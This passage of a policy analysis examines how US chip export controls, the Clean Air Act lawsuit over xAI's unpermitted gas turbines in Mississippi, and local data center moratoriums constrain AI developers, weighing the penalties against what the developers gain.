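|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips with high TPP and fast links | A800, then H800 |
| October 2023 | No more link-speed test, and a new test of density | H20 |
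| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | No new H20 shipments |
| July 2025 | Assurance to Nvidia that H20 sales can resume | H20, with a licence |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 | H200, with a licence |
| November 2026 | Licence for supplying data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies | H200, with a licence, though Nvidia had stopped shipping it |

Under any fixed limit, a chip designer knows how good a product it can still sell, and Nvidia broke no rule by designing up to the limit. The January 2026 change, by contrast, opened sales of the H200, which the 2022 rule would have blocked. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times that of the H20.

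### Approvals and deliveries

On November 19 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the Commerce Department's licence records for China. Exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips, and the department had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If most of the approved chips were H200s, together they would have more computing power than the 620,000 H100-equivalents that xAI was using at the end of 2025. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, although the US Department of War designates both as Chinese military companies.

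BIS seems to have been willing to license chip exports. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees it, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

On February 24 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Beijing was slow to let its companies buy them. In July, analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said the Chinese government was finally allowing purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", while still pursuing self-sufficiency.

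In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips on the mainland. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted the rest to stay outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators suggested keeping them in Hong Kong. That arrangement can satisfy both governments, because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China while China's customs system keeps it separate from the mainland.

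Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended October 25, then stopped shipping, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. If each chip cost $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

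For much of 2026, then, Beijing's restrictions held buyers back, rather than Washington's. A Chinese company that had an American licence but lacked Beijing's permission would have been no better off if the United States had abolished its controls. American controls did still restrict sales of the stronger Blackwell chips, because Washington reviewed those licence applications with a presumption of denial.

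### Smuggled chips

Nobody counts smuggled chips at the border, so researchers estimate the total from known deals and assumptions about undiscovered ones. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving from year to year.

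The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had entered China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. At $60,000 a chip, including a share of the server that holds it, that would be about 17,000 chips, or 67,000 a year at the same rate. This is within Grunewald and Fist's range, though the newspaper could count only the deals it found.

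The median of 140,000 smuggled chips would be about 8% of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, and many buyers shared them. Smuggling could still matter a great deal to a single developer that obtained a large share. In February 2026 a US official accused DeepSeek of training a model on Blackwell chips, which no licence allowed it to have, but did not explain how the government knew.

The known criminal cases are small compared with these estimates. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or less than 4% of the median estimate for 2024. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved customers in China.

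In March 2026 prosecutors brought a larger case, charging three people over an alleged scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and sent many of them on to China.

The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee alleges that Nvidia's licence applications relied on possible smuggling fronts to help with sales, though the records describe proposed transactions and don't prove that anyone smuggled the chips. House Democrats want records on how officials handled the Megaspeed case, a separate investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

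The penalties are more serious than those in California's law because they grow with the size of the breach. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a criminal sentence 20 years. Suppose a trader buys chips for $10 million and sells them in China for $15 million. If the fine is based on the sale price, it could be $30 million. A 20% chance of that fine costs the trader $6 million on average, more than the $5 million profit. A 10% chance costs only $3 million, so only the risk of prison would deter the trader.

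The Chinese developer that ends up with the chips faces little of this risk. The United States can put it on a list that restricts its access to American technology, but has been reluctant to do so. In July, Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticized the Commerce Department for adding no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

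### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer could also use American chips without importing any. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a company barred from buying a leading Nvidia processor could rent time on one in another country. A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, could lawfully buy the chips and sell access to them over the internet. The Chinese customer needed no licence because it received no chips.

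Some Chinese companies may have bought chips outright for their foreign subsidiaries. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it that May. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors tighter controls, argued in a policy brief (FDD, 2026) that dropping the rule let Chinese firms buy high-end chips without a licence for more than a year.

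On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials dispute whether the rules ever had a gap. Lawyers interviewed in Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) also saw the guidance as a clarification of existing rules. Even if they are right, a seller that believed there was a gap could have acted on that belief, so clarifying the rules would still have had some value.

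The rule on renting out computing power took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The same applies if a data center starts serving such customers later. Data centers that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. The bureau will decide case by case, so it could still approve many of these arrangements.

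The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files certain reports. A company like Microsoft therefore doesn't need this licence for its own data center in Malaysia, but the exemption doesn't determine whether Microsoft can rent the chips to a Chinese AI developer.

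A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, counted across a data center or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported that V3's main training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, so 760 H200s could do the same work in about five months. They would need more than four years at peak speed to reach 10^26 operations. The limit therefore allows the training of a model like V3 but would seriously hinder the largest training runs.

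BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, because it considers them less of a security threat. This exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose international business depends on TikTok's recommendations. Regulators also have to check what the chips are used for, which is difficult because the same hardware can run a recommender or train a language model.

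### Did the controls change Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have been fairly open about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were. In its technical paper on V3.2, its December 2025 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to having less computing power than the leading companies. This admission is especially good evidence because companies gain little by pointing out weaknesses in their own products.

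The shortage also limited how many people DeepSeek could serve. In February 2025, after its models suddenly became popular, it stopped letting business customers add credit to their accounts because it didn't have enough servers. Comparing developers' best models would not reveal this effect, since a developer can train a strong model and still lack the chips to offer it widely.

Larger companies made similar complaints. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment than planned that year because of the supply of AI chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power and that delivering existing products used most of his team's resources. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five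 years at under 20%.

These statements suggest that the controls were binding, because Chinese developers would have bought more and better chips without them. Some companies might blame the controls for their own mistakes, but Tencent had the money to spend and DeepSeek's customers were ready to pay.

The effect of export licences on Chinese models is harder to see. Epoch AI estimates that these models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If chips were all that mattered, the gap should have grown as American companies built larger clusters. One reason it may not have grown is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this with their models.

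Another explanation is that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to be more efficient. DeepSeek's engineers wrote custom low-level code for the H800's slow links and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. They would have had much less reason to do this with unrestricted chips. On this view, the controls produced competitors who get more out of limited hardware, and the methods they published helped other Chinese developers catch up.

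Efficiency gains are real, but they make up for a shortage of chips less fully than the efficiency argument implies. A developer's results depend on both how much computing power it has and how well it uses it. Suppose an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and the Chinese company's methods get three times as much from each chip. The American company still has more than three times the effective computing power. Once it copies the published methods, its advantage returns to ten times.

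Developers also have reasons other than scarcity to be efficient. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, although the company had more than a million chips. In 2024, almost two years after the controls began, Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, because weaker training methods doubled the requirement and learning less from the same data doubled it again. So the controls probably made Chinese models somewhat worse than they would otherwise have been, and much more expensive to offer at scale, without opening a wide gap in what the best models could do.

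The effect on China's chip industry may matter more in the long run. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in 2025 because they had taken customers from Nvidia and encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake. FDD shares the concern about Chinese competitors but opposes selling H200s to China, arguing that the sales relieve the pressure on China while it moves to its own chips.

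The disagreement is about whether Chinese companies would stay with Nvidia if they could buy freely. Beijing has made that less likely. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips had already taken over the domestic market by August. If Beijing will restrict imports to protect its chipmakers whatever Washington does, selling H200s gives Chinese developers more computing power now without making them depend on Nvidia later.

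### Who could find another supply

The largest Chinese companies had the most ways to cope with export controls. Tencent's president said in May 2025 that it had enough high-end chips in stock to train several more generations of models. ByteDance and Tencent later got licensed H200s, and both could afford to rent large amounts of computing power abroad. A company that operates internationally can also put chips in a foreign data center to serve foreign users without sending all its data out of China.

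DeepSeek had money, and its parent company had stockpiled about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. A startup founded in 2024 had no such reserve. It could use Chinese chips, rent time in another company's cloud, or buy on an illegal market, where it might pay a high premium for hardware without the manufacturer's support. The January 2026 conditions also favour large buyers, because a company needs security staff and customer-screening procedures before an exporter can vouch for them.

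A small company, such as a startup that adapts an open model, might need only a few dozen chips, and renting that many abroad would use a small part of the 760-chip allowance. But the allowance covers everything a data center supplies to Chinese companies, so a small customer could lose access because a larger one had used most of it.

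## The gas turbines at xAI's data centers

xAI, whose models rank close to the top, got much of the electricity for its chips from gas turbines that it installed around Memphis, Tennessee, without air permits. The Clean Air Act of 1970, which has nothing to do with AI, requires anyone who builds a large new source of air pollution to get a permit first. On paper, the law should bind a leading developer, because a developer can't escape it by training smaller models and the penalties grow every day.

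### A year without a permit in Memphis

The Memphis chamber of commerce announced xAI's first data center in the city, now called Colossus 1, in June 2024. xAI began installing gas turbines soon after, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The center represents xAI's opponents in court, so its account is one-sided, but much of it is based on public records and photographs. In August 2024 the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, had no permit on file for the site. xAI applied for one in January 2025, for 15 turbines. In April aerial photographs showed 35 turbines. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images later that month showed more than 30 in operation.

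On June 17, 2025, the center notified xAI that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, intended to sue. xAI then removed the turbines that its application didn't cover, and on July 2 the health department approved the other 15. By then xAI had been using turbines at the site for about a year.

The threat of a lawsuit seems to have worked within two weeks, after ten months of complaints to the health department had failed. The only evidence for this is the timing, and xAI may have needed fewer turbines by then anyway. The department would not have forced xAI to act, because it decided that "temporary" turbines needed no permit. The NAACP and a local group appealed that decision, but in December 2025 the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to settle. The board therefore never ruled on whether xAI's year of unpermitted operation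 had been legal.

### Across the state line

On July 16, 2025, the day of that appeal, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. The site is just over the state line from Colossus 2, xAI's second and larger Memphis data center. Between August and December the companies installed 27 turbines there, again without a permit, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). Together they can generate at least 495 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

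Moving the turbines to another state is weak evidence of regulatory arbitrage. A former power plant is an obvious place to generate electricity, and Shelby County's health department had been no stricter than Mississippi's regulator. xAI's description of the turbines as mobile and temporary is better evidence, because it kept them outside the permit rules.

xAI applied for a permit in January 2026, this time for 41 permanent turbines. Hundreds of residents attended a hearing on February 17, and the Southern Environmental Law Center reports that nobody spoke in favor during its three hours. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality approved the permit on March 10. The NAACP and two other groups appealed on April 9, and the appeal was apparently still pending in early December.

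The permit didn't cover the trailer-mounted turbines that were already running, and xAI kept adding more. The state counted 46 by early May, according to emails between the regulator and a consultant cited in Gizmodo's *xAI got sued over its gas turbines so it naturally added more*. Court filings put the number at 57 by mid-May, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. The plaintiffs later alleged at least 59, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*.

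| Date | Turbines without a permit in Southaven | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | The state had told xAI that it needed no permit |
| December 2025 | 27 | The Memphis board had dismissed the earlier appeal |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | The NAACP had sued |
| Mid-May 2026 | 57 | The NAACP had asked for an emergency shutdown |
| June 2026 | At least 59, by the plaintiffs' count | The US government was preparing to take xAI's side |

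The lawsuit didn't deter xAI from expanding, and neither did a new statement from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had undercut xAI's legal position in January.

### Why xAI said it needed no permit

The Clean Air Act's construction permits apply to stationary sources, such as factories and power plants. Vehicles and other mobile sources have separate rules. Federal regulations also treat some portable engines as mobile if they stay in one place for less than 12 months, which suits equipment such as building-site generators.

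Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that Mississippi's regulator told xAI in writing in July 2025 that its turbines qualified. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. Because the limit applied to each turbine, a company could in principle have run a plant for years by replacing turbines one at a time.

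These are not small generators. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. But the NAACP's legal argument doesn't depend on their size alone:

1. Federal emission standards cover stationary gas turbines that burn fuel above a certain rate, equivalent to about 3 megawatts of heat. The Southaven turbines each produce an average of 18 megawatts of electricity, so they are far above it.
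2. Those standards define a turbine as stationary if it doesn't move while it works, even if it is mounted on a vehicle for transport.
3. Under the Clean Air Act, an engine that is subject to these standards can't also count as a mobile "nonroad" engine.
4. A stationary source that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year needs a permit before construction begins.

The EPA supported the second step in January 2026, when it revised the standards and wrote that a turbine could sit on a trailer "and still be considered stationary". In another passage, which the NAACP quoted, the agency explained that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources. The environmental groups took this as confirmation that the turbines needed permits. That goes a little beyond the text, because the EPA was setting emission standards, and Greenberg Traurig notes that the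 parties could dispute whether the same definition decides who needs a construction permit. Still, the third step connects the standards to the permit requirement, so after January xAI had much less reason to rely on the state's letter.

### What a permit would have required

According to the NAACP, the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the 250-ton threshold. That figure describes potential emissions, not measured ones. Nitrogen oxides help form smog and can aggravate asthma.

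To get a permit, xAI would have had to show through air modeling that the plant wouldn't push pollution above federal limits, and the public would have had a chance to comment. The permit would also have required the best available control technology, meaning the largest reduction in each pollutant that the regulator considers achievable, taking cost into account. For gas turbines, this often includes a catalyst that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. By going without a permit, xAI avoided having a regulator decide which controls the 27 turbines needed.

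xAI points out that the area meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. In an October brief that Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) describes, it also argued that monitoring and expert modeling showed the turbines had caused no violations and wouldn't cause any. If this is right, the harm to neighbors may be smaller than the NAACP fears. It isn't a defense to the missing permit, however, because the permit program in question applies specifically to areas that already meet the standards. Its purpose is to keep clean air from getting worse.

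### A lawsuit by neighbors

The state had decided that xAI needed no permit, so it wasn't going to penalize the company for lacking one. But the Clean Air Act also allows citizen suits, in which private people or groups ask a federal court to enforce the law against a polluter. They must first warn the company, the state and the EPA. If the government then brings its own case and pursues it diligently, the citizens can't bring theirs. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026 and sued xAI and MZX Tech 60 days later, on April 14.

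It asked the court to declare that the companies had broken the law, shut down the turbines until they had permits, order pollution controls and impose penalties. On May 6 it asked the court for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continued.

SB 53 gives citizens no such right, since only California's attorney general can bring a case. If a regulator there accepts a developer's reading of the rules, as Mississippi's did, the matter normally ends. It continued in Southaven because of the citizen suit. Such suits need plaintiffs who are directly affected, which is easier to show for a noisy power plant half a mile from people's homes than for a poorly tested AI model.

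### The Justice Department takes xAI's side

On June 15 the federal government asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it permanently. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues for this on national security and legal grounds.

The national security argument relied on Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer at the Department of War. He declared that xAI's Grok was one of three models suitable for critical work on the military's Secret and Top Secret networks, and that it had helped American forces hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He argued that a shortage of power or computing capacity would severely affect many of the military's tools. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also supported xAI and warned of damage to the state's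 economy.

Stanley's declaration is good evidence that the military uses Grok, but weaker evidence that it needs these turbines. xAI rents one of its Colossus sites to Anthropic, so it evidently had computing power to spare for a commercial customer. xAI might not be able to end that contract quickly, and moving a classified service takes time. Even so, the government would have had to show that the military's work couldn't run elsewhere. It didn't think it had to justify its decision to the court.

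The department's legal argument was that enforcing federal law is the president's job under Article II of the Constitution, and that citizen suits only fill gaps the government leaves. Because the penalties go to the US Treasury rather than to the plaintiffs, the department saw the NAACP as using the government's own power against its wishes. It concluded that its right to join a citizen suit had to include the right to end it.

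Greenberg Traurig identifies a problem with this argument. A government with limited staff can reasonably decide not to pursue every company that breaks a rule. But neither the EPA nor Mississippi had said that xAI was breaking a rule and had chosen not to pursue it. They had never required a permit. If the government could block a citizen suit on those grounds, citizens would lose the right to sue when they are most likely to need it.

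Although the EPA had written in January that turbines on trailers could be stationary, its administrator, Lee Zeldin, formally joined the motion to dismiss in July. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) report in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* that this corrected an apparent mistake in the original filing.

### The October rulings

On September 18, before Judge Debra Brown had ruled on its motion, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, arguing that her delay amounted to a refusal. Brown held that the appeal was premature, and the appeals court declined to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

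On October 19 Brown allowed the government to join the case but not to end it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that gave the government a right to end the case, in a passage quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represents the NAACP together with the Southern Environmental Law Center.

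On October 30 she refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. xAI had argued that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that citizen suits were unconstitutional. Brown rejected all of these arguments:

- **Mobile sources.** Mississippi's air pollution plan adopts federal rules, and under those rules the plant is not a mobile source. Brown accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the state's view didn't bind the court.
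- **The right to sue.** The NAACP has standing under the Clean Air Act, which means that it is the kind of plaintiff the Act allows to sue.
- **The Constitution.** People who bring citizen suits act for themselves and seek to remedy harm to themselves, so they aren't exercising the president's power.

The Justice Department's point about the Treasury is a fair objection to the penalties, since the NAACP's members wouldn't receive them. The Supreme Court considered a similar objection in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) and held that penalties paid to the government can still help a polluter's neighbors by discouraging further pollution.

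Brown hasn't decided whether xAI broke the law. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, and the NAACP must still prove them. But the number of turbines and the lack of permits are hardly in dispute. xAI's main defense was the legal argument that the turbines were mobile, which the trial court has now rejected. Some lawyers had expected xAI to win. In April, Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI is likely to prevail in NAACP data center lawsuit* (2026) described the turbines as "bridging infrastructure" that would serve only until the site had a grid connection.

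### Comparing the penalty with the gain

The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. The ruling came 199 days after the NAACP sued, so one violation a day over that period comes to about $25 million. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth more than $2 trillion in June, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, so the penalty would be about $1 for every $80,000 of SpaceX's value.

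The penalty is better compared with the value of the computing power that the turbines ran. The data center is a $20 billion project, according to the Altoona Mirror's *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution suit against xAI* (2026). If the equipment loses its value evenly over five years, each idle day costs about $11 million, or 88 times the daily penalty. This probably overstates the cost, because buildings last longer than chips and some of the $20 billion may not have been spent yet. If only half of the $20 billion was in use, an idle day would still cost 44 times the penalty.

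The delay that xAI avoided is harder to estimate. Mississippi took 55 days to approve the 41 permanent turbines, and a permit for 15 turbines in Shelby County took more than five months. On the same assumptions, leaving the data center's equipment idle for 55 days would have cost about $600 million. That is closer to an upper estimate, because a careful company could have reduced the cost by applying early and scheduling its chip deliveries around the permit.

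| What is being compared | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for one violation a day, from the lawsuit to the ruling | 199 × $124,426 | $25 million |
| Penalty for one violation a day, from August 1, 2025 to the ruling | 455 × $124,426 | $57 million |
| Penalty if each of the 27 turbines counts separately, from the lawsuit to the ruling | 27 × 199 × $124,426 | $669 million |
| Idle data center during a 55-day wait for a permit | 55 × $11 million | About $600 million |

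Installation began on August 1, 2025, according to the NAACP's notice to xAI. Assuming one violation a day from that date, the maximum penalty would still be less than a tenth of the cost of waiting. xAI would have had a financial reason to build first even if it had been certain of paying the maximum, and it was far from certain because it had a letter from the state approving what it was doing.

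If the court counts each turbine as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would then exceed the estimated gain. The NAACP also alleges breaches of several separate requirements, which could further multiply the daily penalty. As with SB 53, how violations are counted matters more than the amount the law sets for each one.

A court can impose less than the maximum penalty. The Clean Air Act requires judges to consider the company's good faith and the money it saved by not complying, among other things. The state's letter should help xAI show good faith, at least for 2025, but it helps much less with the 30 or so turbines that xAI added after the EPA's statement in January 2026. The savings count against xAI, so the NAACP has a reason to show the judge how much the early start was worth.

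### What a court can still do

An injunction would hurt xAI far more than a fine would. In August xAI told the court that without the plant, Grok "would largely cease to function", according to Benzinga (2026). In October it added that a shutdown would cause billions of dollars in losses and affect other companies' models that use its facilities, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If these statements are accurate, a few weeks without the turbines would cost xAI more than the most likely penalties for the whole period.

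But the same facts make a preliminary injunction harder to get, because a judge has to weigh the harm to both sides and the public interest before granting one. xAI has military customers and hundreds of millions of users who depend on power from the turbines, and it has them partly because it started the turbines before anyone could stop it. A company that had asked for permission first could only have argued that a refusal would delay a data center nobody used yet.

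Delay has helped xAI too. The court scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24, but the government's intervention and appeal pushed it back. As of November 22, more than six months after the injunction was requested, Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* listed no order later than October 30. Running the turbines in the meantime was lawful only if xAI is right about the permits.

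xAI argues that the problem is already resolving itself. A state order sets a retirement date for each temporary turbine, "nearly a dozen" had gone by October, and the site is moving to permanent turbines with permits. If it retires the rest before Brown rules on the injunction, there may be nothing left to shut down, much as in Memphis. However, xAI removed its unpermitted Memphis turbines before anyone had sued, whereas the Southaven turbines were running when the NAACP filed its complaint. Retiring them now wouldn't erase the penalties for the days when they ran.

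Brown could also stop short of a full shutdown by requiring pollution controls by a fixed date, or by making the state's retirement schedule faster and enforceable by the federal court. Either order would reduce the pollution without suddenly cutting off Grok. But xAI would keep the head start it gained from the computing power it has already used, which may matter more in a race between developers than anything the court can still order.

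The government is still trying to end the case. On October 23 it asked Brown to declare that the suit can't proceed over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). If she refuses, it could take the question back to the Fifth Circuit. That court has examined environmental citizen suits closely in recent years, according to Greenberg Traurig. A ruling for the government there would end the NAACP's case and leave only the EPA, which has asked for the case to be dismissed, and the state, which told xAI it needed no permit, to enforce the Clean Air Act in Southaven.

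## Local bans on data centers

xAI could start its turbines before anyone ruled on the permits because Mississippi's regulator had agreed that it needed none. Towns and counties are often less accommodating. They control how people may use land, so they can refuse a data center before a developer breaks ground. Since 2023 local governments have adopted more than 300 bans and moratoriums, most of them in 2026, according to Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*. A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, reported 173 new ones in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025.

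The restrictions are popular. *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* (Garimella, 2026) cites polls in which almost 70% of people in both parties oppose data centers, whether or not they live near one. Garimella argues that for the first time in 20 years, ordinary people control something that the largest technology companies need. How much leverage this gives them depends on how many other sites a company can choose from.

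### What a moratorium can stop

A large data center needs approvals from several authorities. The town or county decides whether its zoning allows a data center on the site, then reviews the site plan and issues building permits. The state usually handles permits for air pollution and water discharge. The utility and the grid operator have to agree to supply the electricity. A local moratorium covers only the local approvals, and sometimes only one of them. A pause on rezoning, for example, doesn't stop a project whose land already has the right zoning.

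A moratorium mainly affects projects that start late, because those that already have their approvals can usually go ahead. In most states, a developer that holds a valid permit and has done substantial work under it gains a vested right to finish under the old rules. Some states protect a developer as soon as it files a complete application. Without such protection, a council could cancel a building after the foundations were in, and few banks would lend for construction.

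Most local moratoriums are also short. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes them as mostly pauses while officials write development standards, rather than outright bans. The examples below come from Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

| Place | Adopted in 2026 | Length | Was there a project to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpersville, Alabama | August 3 | Six months | No, but developers had approached neighboring communities |
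| Superior, Wisconsin | June 16 | One year | Google had proposed one in a neighboring city, across the state line |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | June 30 | 18 months | No, the county acted in advance |
| Independence County, Arkansas | August 10 | Through 2031 | No, the county was worried about its water supply |

None of the four measures stopped a known project on the day it passed. Superior's moratorium has no force in Hermantown, Minnesota, where Google wants to build its $2 billion data center. Such measures may still discourage developers from proposing projects, but nobody can count any proposals they prevented. Elsewhere, local governments have acted after specific proposals, and the law firm Perkins Coie (2026) describes clusters of such township moratoriums in Michigan and Kansas.

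The number of restrictions depends on what one counts. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a figure of more than 530 local laws, which includes laws that restrict data centers without banning them.

A developer can sometimes hide what it is building. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, warns local officials to look out for vague descriptions such as "light industrial" or "technology park", and for applicants that use limited liability companies, according to *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026). More often, a developer can leave. In *Approaching US data centers in a new political environment* (2026), the law firm Torys advises investors to look for land contracts that let either side withdraw if the zoning fails. A buyer with such a contract loses its planning costs and some time, but not the price of the land.

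For a developer, breaking a moratorium is much worse than building elsewhere. A county can order work to stop and refuse to let anyone occupy the finished building, leaving the developer with a data center it cannot use. That could cost far more than the fines in California's SB 53. Local bans are therefore hard to defy, but they cover few of the important sites.

### New York's pause

A state moratorium can cover many more sites than a county one. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that made New York the first state to impose one. The order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers using at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. The state plans to use the time to write rules that protect electricity customers, the environment and the grid. Maine's legislature voted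 earlier that year to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it didn't exempt one project with strong local support.

New York's threshold exempts small data centers but covers the kind of site that frontier developers use. A 49-megawatt data center would avoid the order, but 49 megawatts is about a tenth of what xAI's first 27 turbines in Southaven can generate. A company would have little reason to build that much smaller to avoid a one-year delay. It could avoid the order by moving to Pennsylvania, but not by moving to another county in New York, because the state issues the permits.

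SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction, estimated that the order had delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity, Davis and Olson reported. The pause binds those projects if their developers would otherwise have gone ahead. But the delayed capacity is small compared with the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to open across the United States in 2027.

Oregon had already frozen data center development on state land. On October 9, it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until July 1, 2027.

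### A project-by-project audit

SemiAnalysis also assessed whether local restrictions would delay each data center project planned in the areas they cover. In September, it found that only about 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts planned in those areas, or about 8%, faced delay (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). By mid-October, the figure was 2.3 of about 21 gigawatts, or 11%, in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The October audit left out the state freeze on permits in Texas.

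Local bans on data centers tend not to affect the projects. Some projects lie outside the area a ban covers, as Google's does in Hermantown. Others already have the approval that the government has stopped issuing, or never needed it. In other cases, the ban doesn't affect the project's timeline.

A moratorium's effect on a developer depends on when the developer needs approval. If it expects to apply for site-plan approval in ten months, a six-month moratorium doesn't delay it, because it can spend those months designing the buildings, ordering transformers and negotiating for power. A one-year moratorium delays it by at least two months, plus however long the county takes to work through the backlog of applications. The same one-year pause could ruin a developer that needs approval next week and is paying interest on a large loan. Barkin and colleagues report that most of the exposed capacity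 either had legal protection or didn't need the affected approval until after the pause expired.

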